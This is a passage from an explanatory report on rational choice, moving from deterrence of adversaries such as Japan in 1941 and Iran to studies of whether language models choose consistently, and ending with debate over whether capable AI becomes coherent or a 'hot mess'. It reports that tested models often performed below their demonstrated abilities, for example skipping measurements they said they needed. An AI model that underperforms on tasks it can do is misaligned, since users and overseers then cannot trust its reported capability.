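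Elkus uses Japan in 1941 as his example of a government that accepted terrible odds. The United States had cut off Japan's oil and wanted it to withdraw from China. Japan's leaders expected to lose their empire if they gave way, so even a small chance of winning a war could make fighting look better.

Suppose that if Japan yields, it is certain to lose its empire. If it fights, it keeps the empire with probability 0.1, and otherwise loses it and suffers devastation. Let losing the empire peacefully have a utility of 0 and keeping it a utility of 100, and suppose devastation lowers utility by 100w. Then w measures how much the leaders mind devastation compared with losing the empire.

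EU(yield) = 0

EU(war) = 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100w = 10 − 90w

War is the better choice whenever w is below 1/9, or about 0.11. Leaders with w = 0.05 would get 5.5 from war, so they fight. Leaders with w = 0.2 would get −8 from war, so they yield. Both groups maximise expected utility with the same beliefs and options, so an observer who knows only that they are rational can't tell which group a threat will deter.

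The example also shows why a bigger threat may be the wrong remedy. If w is 0.05 and the Americans threaten devastation twice as bad, w rises to 0.10, and war is still worth 1. If they instead let Japan keep a part of the empire worth 6, yielding becomes the better choice. (A concession might encourage further demands later, which a single decision like this leaves out.)

Yielding can also carry a cost of its own. Faris (2025), in *Tailoring Deterrence*, quotes the historian Louis Morton's judgement that Japan's leaders thought defeat better than "humiliation and submission". If humiliation costs 100h and the chance of keeping the empire by war is p, the leaders fight whenever

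w < (p + h) / (1 − p).

| Chance that war keeps the empire | Cost of humiliation | Leaders fight if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 0.93 |

Moinian's second wrong assumption is that the Iranian regime will break at a fixed threshold of pain. She mainly complains that Washington keeps stopping short of that threshold. In April it began a blockade that cost Iran $500 million a day, by the Trump administration's estimate, and in June it paused the blockade without winning a meaningful concession. The formula suggests a further problem, that the threshold moves. It rises when leaders become more hopeful about the war or when an opponent makes yielding more humiliating.

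In August 1941 Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, assured President Roosevelt that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Japan attacked in December. Acheson was right about the disaster, but his reassurance also assumed that Japan's leaders minded disaster more than submission. Leaders who minded submission more would fight even if they saw no chance of winning.

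### Caution and shared values

Acheson expected rational leaders to be cautious, and American intelligence analysts made a similar mistake in 1962. John McCone, the director of the CIA, later explained that the analysts had been so sure the Soviet Union would avoid a confrontation over missiles in Cuba that they tended to dismiss evidence of missiles there. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had accepted a risk that the analysts would not have taken in his place.

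Knowing that a government wants to survive doesn't tell us how cautious it will be. According to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, one camp in Iran holds that nuclear weapons would guarantee the regime's survival and prevent future attacks. Others doubt that a bomb would give Iran this immunity and warn that trying to build one would be dangerous. Both camps can want the regime to survive and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about the consequences of pursuing a bomb.

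Observers also tend to assume that a rational opponent shares their values, which strategists call mirror-imaging. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined an adequate nuclear deterrent as the ability to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. This standard rested on a judgement about what would be unbearable. Payne (2022) argues in *Deterrence Is Not Rocket Science* that American officials made that judgement by their own values and assumed it held for everyone. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would regard a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder.

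In August 1945, after atomic bombs had destroyed two Japanese cities, the war minister, Korechika Anami, still opposed surrender. In a shorter version of her paper, Faris reports him asking whether it would not be wondrous for the whole nation to be destroyed "like a beautiful flower". Anami could choose means to suit his ends, but those ends included a kind of national honour that Bundy's leaders would have given up to save a single city. Payne adds that anthropologists had helped American leaders see that respecting the emperor's position would be crucial to getting Japan's armies to surrender. Their advice concerned what the Japanese valued, which no general theory of rational choice could have supplied.

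### Skill, recklessness and madness

When an adversary plans its attacks well, people may assume that its overall strategy is also sound. The political scientist Robert Pape studied 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and found that nearly all belonged to organised campaigns, usually meant to drive foreign forces out of territory the attackers claimed. Target governments made at least some concession after six of the 11 campaigns that had ended. Pape concluded in 2003 that suicide terrorism has a strategic logic, and that the leaders who direct it are rational even if many of the bombers are not.

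Another political scientist, Max Abrahms, replied in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He examined 28 groups and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 stated policy goals. The groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers had achieved none. His findings differ from Pape's partly because Pape counted partial concessions to particular campaigns, while Abrahms asked whether groups achieved their stated goals.

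A strategy that succeeds only 7% of the time may still be sound if the group's other options are hopeless, which would put it in much the same position as Japan in 1941. A well-concealed and well-timed bombing is evidence of skill at bombing, but not of a sound strategy. In a later article, Abrahms suggested that many members join for comradeship rather than politics. If he is right, a group may serve its members' real objective well while failing at the one in its manifesto.

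The opposite mistake is to conclude from one reckless act that an adversary is mad. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, Fidel Castro cabled Khrushchev to urge a pre-emptive nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba, which he expected within days. Khrushchev later said that Castro had failed to think through the obvious consequences. But if Castro believed that an invasion would destroy the revolution whatever he did, he had little left to protect by holding back. According to Faris, some Cuban leaders were willing to sacrifice the country for socialism, and Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, told Che Guevara that "it isn't worth dying beautifully".

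The Cuban and Soviet governments shared an ideology and faced the same American forces, but they differed over what was worth dying for. Anyone who attributed Castro's proposal to madness would have had no reason to think an offer could influence him. Castro had proposed a strike if the United States invaded Cuba, and President Kennedy removed that condition by pledging not to invade as part of the settlement of the crisis.

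Leaders may also act recklessly on purpose. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that Moscow would think him capable of anything and press North Vietnam to make concessions. A Soviet analyst who concluded from the alert that Nixon had lost his reason would have believed exactly what Nixon wanted. (As with the mouse and its cheese, a single act fits many combinations of goals, beliefs and competence.)

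### A government is not one person

This report has so far treated Japan and Iran as if each had one set of preferences. The political scientist Graham Allison challenged this habit in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis, which he expanded into the book *Essence of Decision*. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but then built the launch sites in the open, in a pattern that American analysts recognised from aerial photographs of Soviet territory. A single decision-maker intent on secrecy would have hidden the sites too. Allison argued that the construction teams followed their usual procedures, which came from sites at home where nobody had needed camouflage.

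Allison also described policy as the result of bargaining between officials with different interests. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected in 1992 that he had compared these explanations with too crude a version of the rational-actor model, since the model can allow for uncertainty and strategic thinking. Their objection defends the model, but anyone who uses it still has to decide whose preferences go into it.

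If one minister has a w of 0.05 and another a w of 0.2, the decision to go to war depends on who has the final say. A cabinet that decides by majority vote may not have consistent preferences, since its votes can form a circle like the one among the three flats.

Iran in 2026 illustrates the difficulty. My Central Oregon's *Trump now says Iran's government is 'seriously fractured'* reports that in April Trump told an interviewer that Iran's leaders were "much more rational", then within hours called its government "seriously fractured". Both descriptions could be true, but a fractured government may not act on any one person's calculations. According to Chatham House's *Iran's calculus*, the Supreme National Security Council approved the June memorandum by 12 votes to one, after the new supreme leader had delegated the decision to it.

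Pressure can also change who makes the decisions. Another Stimson Center analysis notes that outside military pressure on Iran has often strengthened the hardliners. A threat that would deter the present leaders might therefore bring to power others who mind devastation less.

### How much do we need to know about an opponent?

Defenders of the simple model of a rational opponent have a good argument for it, despite all these ways to go wrong. Elkus points out that American decision-makers have for decades faced adversaries about whom they lacked reliable information, from the Soviet Union to al-Qaeda. A model that needs only a few assumptions is attractive when nobody can get a detailed description of the adversary, and relying on a detailed description that turns out to be wrong may be worse than having none.

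The model works best when the missing information would hardly change the answer. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that any state will be deterred by an opponent whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike and hit back, so nobody needs to study the deterred state's leaders. In terms of the Japanese example, he was claiming that nuclear war makes w enormous for everyone. Leaders with w = 10 would fight only if their chance of success were above 91%, and leaders with w = 50 only if it were above 98%. Although the second group minds devastation five times as much, in practice both stay at peace. Castro's cable suggests that Waltz went too far in saying *any* state, although the leaders who controlled the missiles behaved as he would have predicted.

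The model can also predict the direction of a change without knowing w. Whatever the leaders' values, a better chance of victory makes war more attractive, and a better offer makes it less attractive. A government deciding whether to strengthen a threat or an offer may not need to know more than that, at least if it can do either without giving up much.

Political scientists debated the evidence for such models in a 1989 issue of *World Politics*. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended rational deterrence theory, which holds that a challenger attacks only when it expects to do better by attacking than by holding back. They claimed only that leaders tend to act as if they make these calculations, whether or not they actually do. They also argued that historians who reported frequent failures of deterrence had mostly studied crises, and so had missed the cases where a threat prevented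 one.

Suppose 100 states face a threat. Ninety stay quiet, ten start a crisis, and seven of those ten go on to attack. A historian who studies only the crises finds that deterrence failed in 70% of cases, when the true figure may be 7%.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied that a quiet state may never have wanted to attack. If 80 of the quiet 90 did not want to, threats were tested on only 20 states and failed with seven of them, or 35%. Lebow and Stein later re-examined a leading collection of deterrence cases and rejected most of them, partly because they found no evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack. Nobody can calculate a success rate without first deciding what each government wanted, which the simple theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

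Lebow and Stein also objected that, in their case studies, leaders under severe pressure often convinced themselves that a challenge would succeed. Argentina's military rulers, in trouble at home when they seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, persuaded themselves that Britain would not fight to retake them. In the Japanese example, p and h were separate numbers. If leaders think wishfully, p rises with h, because the more they dread yielding, the better their chances in a war look to them. Extra pressure could then make an attack more likely, so Lebow and Stein recommended that governments sometimes try to reassure an opponent instead of threatening it.

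Payne concludes, more practically, that governments should tailor deterrence to each opponent. In his framework, analysts first identify the opponent, the issue and the action to be deterred. They then study the leaders' motives, their tolerance of loss and risk, how highly they rank the issue, how they understand American threats, and how free they are to give way. Analysts choose a threat and a way of communicating it only after this study. In effect, Payne asks them to estimate w, p and h before relying on the formula. He admits that analysts will never predict with full confidence, and claims only that informed speculation is better than uninformed speculation.

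That modest claim is hard to dispute, but tailoring gives analysts so many factors to choose from that they can explain almost any decision after the event. A profile therefore deserves trust only if analysts have used it to forecast decisions. Payne also concludes that the United States needs a wide range of weapons to suit different opponents. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because close study may show that an opponent fears humiliation or collapse, and no additional weapon would help with either. Some modellers already combine the two approaches. Elkus mentions the game theorist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who often consults experts on a country at length before choosing the preferences for a simple model.

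In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states are usually rational. They call a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and emerges from genuine deliberation. They do not require leaders to maximise expected utility, because leaders seldom have reliable probabilities. By this standard, they judge that Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were rational, but that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was not.

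Mearsheimer and Rosato are right to separate rationality from success, and that a disastrous decision can follow a serious debate. Critics who study the psychology of leaders, such as Keren Yarhi-Milo, object that the two scholars underestimate the biases that affect how leaders choose theories and read evidence. The standard is also of limited use for forecasting, because credible theories may support opposite policies, so two rational governments in the same position can do opposite things. Outsiders also rarely learn how a government deliberated until the archives open.

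Mearsheimer and Rosato's one requirement about goals is that a rational state must put its own survival first. This would make their verdict more informative, since it would exclude Anami's willingness to see Japan destroyed. But Hume rejected this kind of requirement on goals, and an adversary's careful planning does not show that it puts survival first.

### Overestimating an opponent

Observers can also overestimate how far an opponent reasons. This error can be measured in a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a stated fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who expects this should guess 33. A player who expects others to guess 33 should guess 22, and so on down towards 0. When everybody guesses 0, nobody can gain by changing only their own guess, which game theorists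 call a Nash equilibrium. Real people rarely reason that far, so a player who guesses 0 usually loses.

In *Strategizing with AI*, published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models current in 2024 and 2025 play this game. They described to the models the opponents from earlier experiments with people, and collected 50 answers from each model for each version. The table shows the average guesses in four versions with 18 players. The "best guess" is the number that would have hit the target exactly if the other 17 players had averaged the same as the people in the original experiment.

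| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Best guess | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one-half | 27.1 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.0 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 23.3 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 |
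| Game theory conference, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Llama overestimated its opponents every time. In the first version, its average guess of 2 would have lost to any student who chose a number from 3 to 23. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says that all the models often play "too smart" and lose, but the averages don't support so broad a claim. Gemini guessed too low in three of the four versions, but the two GPT-4o models guessed too high in three, and Claude came very close in the first. Alekseenko and colleagues did not stage contests or count wins. They treated lower guesses as more sophisticated, but a guess below the human average isn't necessarily too low, because the winning number is below that average too.

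The instructions may have encouraged the error by stating that each model had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, which could lead to mirror-imaging. A model that can follow the reasoning down to 0, and treats the students as its equals, has some reason to predict that they will do the same.

With only two players and a fraction of two-thirds, a player doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. The target is always below the midpoint between the two guesses, so the lower guess wins and 0 can never lose. None of the models' answers explained this. GPT-4o mini, for example, reasoned about what untrained first-year students would probably pick and chose 22.

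People make similar assumptions about machines. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that the same participants chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. Whether a lower number helps depends on the model. The best reply to 17 opponents would be about 2 if they guessed as Llama did in the second row of the table, and about 14 if they guessed as GPT-4o did.

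## Do AI systems that choose well on one task choose well on others?

In the Chinese supermarket study, people who invested consistently were no more consistent than others when they shopped for food. AI systems might be different, since developers can train a single system on many kinds of tasks and give it almost any goal. A theorem also gives conditions under which success at some goals shows that a system has the knowledge needed for others.

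### What an agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses its actions one at a time. Its environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal may be a single state to reach or a series of steps to complete in order, and its depth is the number of steps. The agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

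They prove that an observer who knows how such an agent acts for each goal can work out the environment's probabilities. Suppose a robot has a lever that lights a lamp with some unknown probability. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways: go left and then light the lamp more than k times in 50 pulls, or go right and then light it k times or fewer. A competent robot will take whichever route is more likely to succeed. When k is 0, it goes left unless the lever hardly ever works. As we repeat the request with higher values of k, it eventually switches to going right. If it switches at about 15, the lever works about 30% of the time. We learned this from the robot's choices alone, so its policy must contain the information.

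More generally, if an action leads to a particular state with probability P, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model of its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

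A second theorem covers agents that only have to succeed at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent performs perfectly on all of these goals, we can't use its performance to narrow down any of the probabilities. If one lever lights the lamp more often than another, the best policy is to pull that lever whether it works 90% of the time or 9%, so the agent only has to know which lever is better.

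Doing very well on one short-term objective is weak evidence that an AI system is generally competent. Success at many long-term goals is much stronger evidence, because it suggests the system has an accurate model of its environment, which it could in principle use to plan for any well-defined goal there.

An agent can apparently contain the information it needs to reach a goal and still fail to reach it. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, yet the researchers could still use them to recover a model of the environment with a low average error.

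The theorem also assumes the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and randomness, and to less general agents. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. An agent can pursue every goal perfectly in one environment without knowing which of two linked variables causes the other, but it may need to know that when conditions change.

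### Splitting a budget

The theorem is about competence, and Richens and colleagues do not assume that a competent agent has consistent preferences. Economists have tested whether language models have consistent preferences, using the tests they use on people.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each set of 25 choices, the model divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The goods were either two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave similar tasks to 347 Americans. The model chose more consistently than the people did. Andrews notes in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that the model's average CCEI, a score from 0 to 1 for how nearly choices fit a single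 utility function, was above 0.997 in all four areas.

The score dropped significantly when the researchers told the model how many points one unit cost instead of how many units one point would buy, even though it could buy exactly the same baskets either way. The score also dropped when the model had to pick from a list of 11 baskets instead of naming its own.

Like the investor who put everything in one account, a program can get a perfect score by following a simple rule. If it always spent 50 points on each good, it would score 1 in all four areas. Its choices would be as consistent when dividing money with a stranger as when buying tomatoes, even though it never weighed the options.

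*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) tested whether specialists would do better. Wen instructed OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or an agent with no specialism, and had it make 100 sets of 25 choices in each role.

| Role | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, new version | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
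| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialisation makes agents less rational. The CCEI scores fit that conclusion, but the violations of GARP, the consistency test for spending choices, don't clearly fit it, because the biotechnology expert had fewer violations than one of the basic agents did. Wen also compares the specialists with the GPT of the 2023 experiment, but that was a different model, so the role can't be the only reason for any difference. The comparison gives GPT's average CCEI as 0.873, which doesn't match the figure of more than 0.997.

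The specialists scored so low that I suspect they misunderstood the task, rather than that their expertise conflicted with economics. Simulated people who chose at random in the Chinese investment task had an average CCEI of 0.635, but an agent that read prices backwards could score far lower. Suppose one good costs 1 point and the other 4, and the prices then swap. An agent that spends all 100 points on the more expensive good each time gets a CCEI of 0.25, because in each round the basket it bought in the other round would have cost only 25 points. We can't tell from Wen's results whether anything like this happened. The specialists were also one model under different instructions, so we can learn little from them about systems that developers have trained for a single field.

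### Identical portfolios and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios. Each question gave the expected return and the standard deviation (a measure of risk) of two portfolios, and the model had to answer A or B without reasoning first. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models favoured it.

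The table shows three other scores, each with a maximum of 1. Transitivity is the share of cases in which a model that favoured a over b, and b over c, also favoured a over c. The second score is 1 if the model is equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios, and 0 if it always picks the same label. The third tests independence of irrelevant alternatives by adding a portfolio worse than both others. If the odds between the original two change by a factor of f, the score is 2/(1 + f), so a change from 3:1 odds to even odds scores 0.5.

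| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
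| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |

Most of the models ranked portfolios consistently but were strongly biased towards one position when the portfolios were identical. Both can be true because position mostly acts as a tie-breaker. Buchanan and Foster gave seven of the models each pair in both orders and counted how often the model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a higher risk, and in 42% where the two were about equally good by the model's estimated preferences.

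An investor loses nothing if the model always picks the first of two identical portfolios. The 14% is more worrying, because an investor could get different advice by listing the same two options in the opposite order. The transitivity scores also come from averages over both orders, so someone who asks each question once may get more contradictions than the table shows.

The independence scores make the models' choices look less consistent than they are. A model that favours A over B by 9 to 1, and then by 3 to 1 when a useless third option is added, scores only 0.5, even though it favours A both times, whereas the tea-party guest switched to a different slice. Buchanan and Foster find that the models' order of preference is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences varies.

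They also estimated each model's risk aversion, β. Their formula values a portfolio at μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent and R is μ² plus the square of the standard deviation. Given a choice between a portfolio with an 8% expected return and a 10% standard deviation and one with 12% and 30%, a model should take the riskier one if its β is below 4/880, or about 0.0045. Every model had a positive β, but Qwen 3 (14B), at 0.0033, should take the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3, at 0.0114, should take the safer one.

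The wording of the question could matter as much as the choice of model. When the researchers presented the same options in a compact list, the estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which reverses its predicted choice in this example. Gemma 4's estimates varied much less, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for all three wordings.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning first, the bias toward one position grew in all of them, roughly tripling in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 (8B) it also switched from the first option to the second. None of the 12 models is among the strongest at the end of 2026. Other tests of reasoning have had better results. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that did more reasoning complied much better with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

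Developers can also train a model to be more consistent. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 (8B) to be almost indifferent to risk, with a target β of 0.0001, and another to be more risk-averse, with a target of 0.0045. On new questions, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.0046, and both copies scored about 0.99 for identical options, up from 0.84. The same model can therefore learn to follow either objective consistently. They tested the copies only on portfolios, so the training may not have made the copies more consistent about anything else.

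### A separate test for each kind of choice

Andrews proposes routinely using consistency tests like these to evaluate and train models. The tests need no answer key, and a computer can generate as many questions as the tester wants.

One proposed test checks whether a model's beliefs are coherent. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%. By those estimates, a ticket that pays 50p if it rains is worth 35p, and one that pays 50p if it doesn't is worth 25p. Anyone who sells the model both tickets at those prices collects 60p and pays out 50p, whether or not it rains. A second test applies GARP to budgets. A third checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could together explain a model's investments. A model with coherent beliefs and coherent preferences might pass the first two tests but fail the third because it doesn't combine them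 properly.

If a model's choices pass one of these tests, they are consistent in the sense tested, but its next choices might not be. Andrews suggests testing for consistency within each of many contexts, such as groceries, retirement savings and the use of time. Andrews also points out that even a model that passed in every context could have terrible beliefs and a terrible objective.

### What models endorse and what they choose

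In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested whether language models follow the principles they endorse. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then described specific situations in which the model had to pick one of two options. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it in 50% of the situations, the gap is 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

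Although the averages are almost equal, the two models fell short in different places.

| Subject | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Moral questions | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Returning favours and similar exchanges | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Someone who tested GPT-4.1 only on fairness would badly underestimate its gap on reciprocal exchanges. But each row is based on only four to six general questions, so a few odd questions could account for much of the difference.

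Some of the items are odd. In one, the model answers whether people generally put looks before money when they choose a partner, then plays Peter, who must choose between a very attractive woman and a slightly richer one. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself. In a fairer item, the model answers whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then chooses "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. A model that answers yes, and then always makes the nurse a woman and the engineer a man, contradicts its own answer.

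### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure tested earlier on the mouse, does not adjust for ability.

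In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10%. The researchers test how well the model can measure with a separate task in which it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate which blocks it would pick if it made errors of the same size in the tower task.

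Here is an illustration with two imaginary models and five blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average tower with full use of its measuring ability | 17.0 cm | 16.4 cm |
| Average tower it actually builds | 16.5 cm | 16.4 cm |
| GD | 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75 | 1.4 / 1.4 = 1 |

Model A builds slightly taller towers but scores lower because it measures less carefully than it could. If we looked only at tower height, we would think A was the more dedicated builder.

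In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Besides the tallest-tower task, the models had to work out how to split blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible, build such towers despite random mishaps and distracting text, and do all of this without knowing the block heights in advance.

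Most of the models performed below their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the decline, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below its abilities.

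The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions, they also ranked similarly on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a general property of a model. But all the tasks involved blocks and the same set of commands, and people's consistency scores also matched better when the tasks looked alike. Everitt and colleagues say establishing the property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

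How well a model did one part of a task on its own was a poor guide to how well it did the larger tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower to someone else's plan, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan.

### Right once or right every time

Even on a single task, one good result may not predict the next. Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions, wording each question in five ways. The first model answers 80 questions correctly in every wording and the other 20 in none. The second answers every question correctly in four of the five wordings. Both get 80% of their answers right, but if we count only the questions answered correctly in every wording, the first scores 80% and the second scores zero.

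*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmark scores can make such models look alike. It measures how success is spread across questions and wordings for more than 20 models on six benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, general knowledge and tool use. Which model is better depends on what the user needs. Someone who can check an answer and try again may prefer the second model, but someone who has to rely on a single answer should prefer the first, as long as their questions are among its 80.

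### Are the prompts to blame?

One objection to these tests is that they measure the effects of prompts rather than preferences, because a language model has no objective that lasts from one conversation to the next. On this view, each prompt creates a new character with its own aims, and two characters can disagree without either being inconsistent. Andrews partly accepts this and recommends keeping to one role within each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

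The reply explains some of the gaps Gu and colleagues found, since the model need not share Peter's taste in partners. It doesn't explain why Wen's economist contradicted himself within a single role, although Wen's results have other problems.

It is also hard to apply to the position bias. Buchanan and Foster kept the instructions and the two portfolios the same and changed only the order of the portfolios, which should not matter to an investor. The difference between the two ways of stating prices to GPT-3.5 should not matter either. If we said that each order or format creates a character with a different objective, we could explain any choices at all, just as we could with unlimited rationales. We would also have to stop crediting the models with their high transitivity scores, because those scores combine answers to many separate prompts.

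The models had shown that they could measure better than they did, so their low scores on the tower task still mean that they did not fully pursue the goal stated in the prompt. But the scores do not show that the models were irrational by every objective they might have had. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained them to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that gives weight to speed has a reason to stop measuring early.

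When a test question has a right answer, a model's preferences don't change what that answer is. A model that answers a factual question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another has made a mistake, whichever character the prompt led it to adopt.

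## Do AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable?

Many of the models that contradicted themselves in these tests are no longer the best available, and writers on AI disagree about whether better ones will be more consistent. Some predict that capable agents will come under pressure to pursue a single coherent objective, because inconsistency wastes resources. Others predict that agents will behave less coherently as they become more intelligent.

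### A pressure against waste

Katja Grace makes the first forecast in her reply to Shah. Her example is an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership that offers less than the $5 one.

As Shah pointed out, some utility function fits even these choices. But if the assistant really prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Its developers have a similar reason to change it, and less wasteful agents may outcompete it. Grace expects such changes to make agents better at pursuing roughly what they already wanted. For example, an agent that trades a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and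 is unlikely to develop a desire for something unrelated.

In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace claims that there is pressure on advanced AI to become coherent, but not that it must. She says the pressure will change an agent only if the agent detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, wants to avoid the loss, and is able to alter its own preferences. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem.

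Developers may be able to make an AI system more consistent, which the system can't do for itself. For example, Buchanan and Foster's retrained model became more consistent about portfolios. But nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is across everything an agent does.

### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, made the second forecast in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He argued that people seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly sabotage their own plans. He had also noticed that when language models did something unexpected, they almost never seemed to be pursuing another clear goal.

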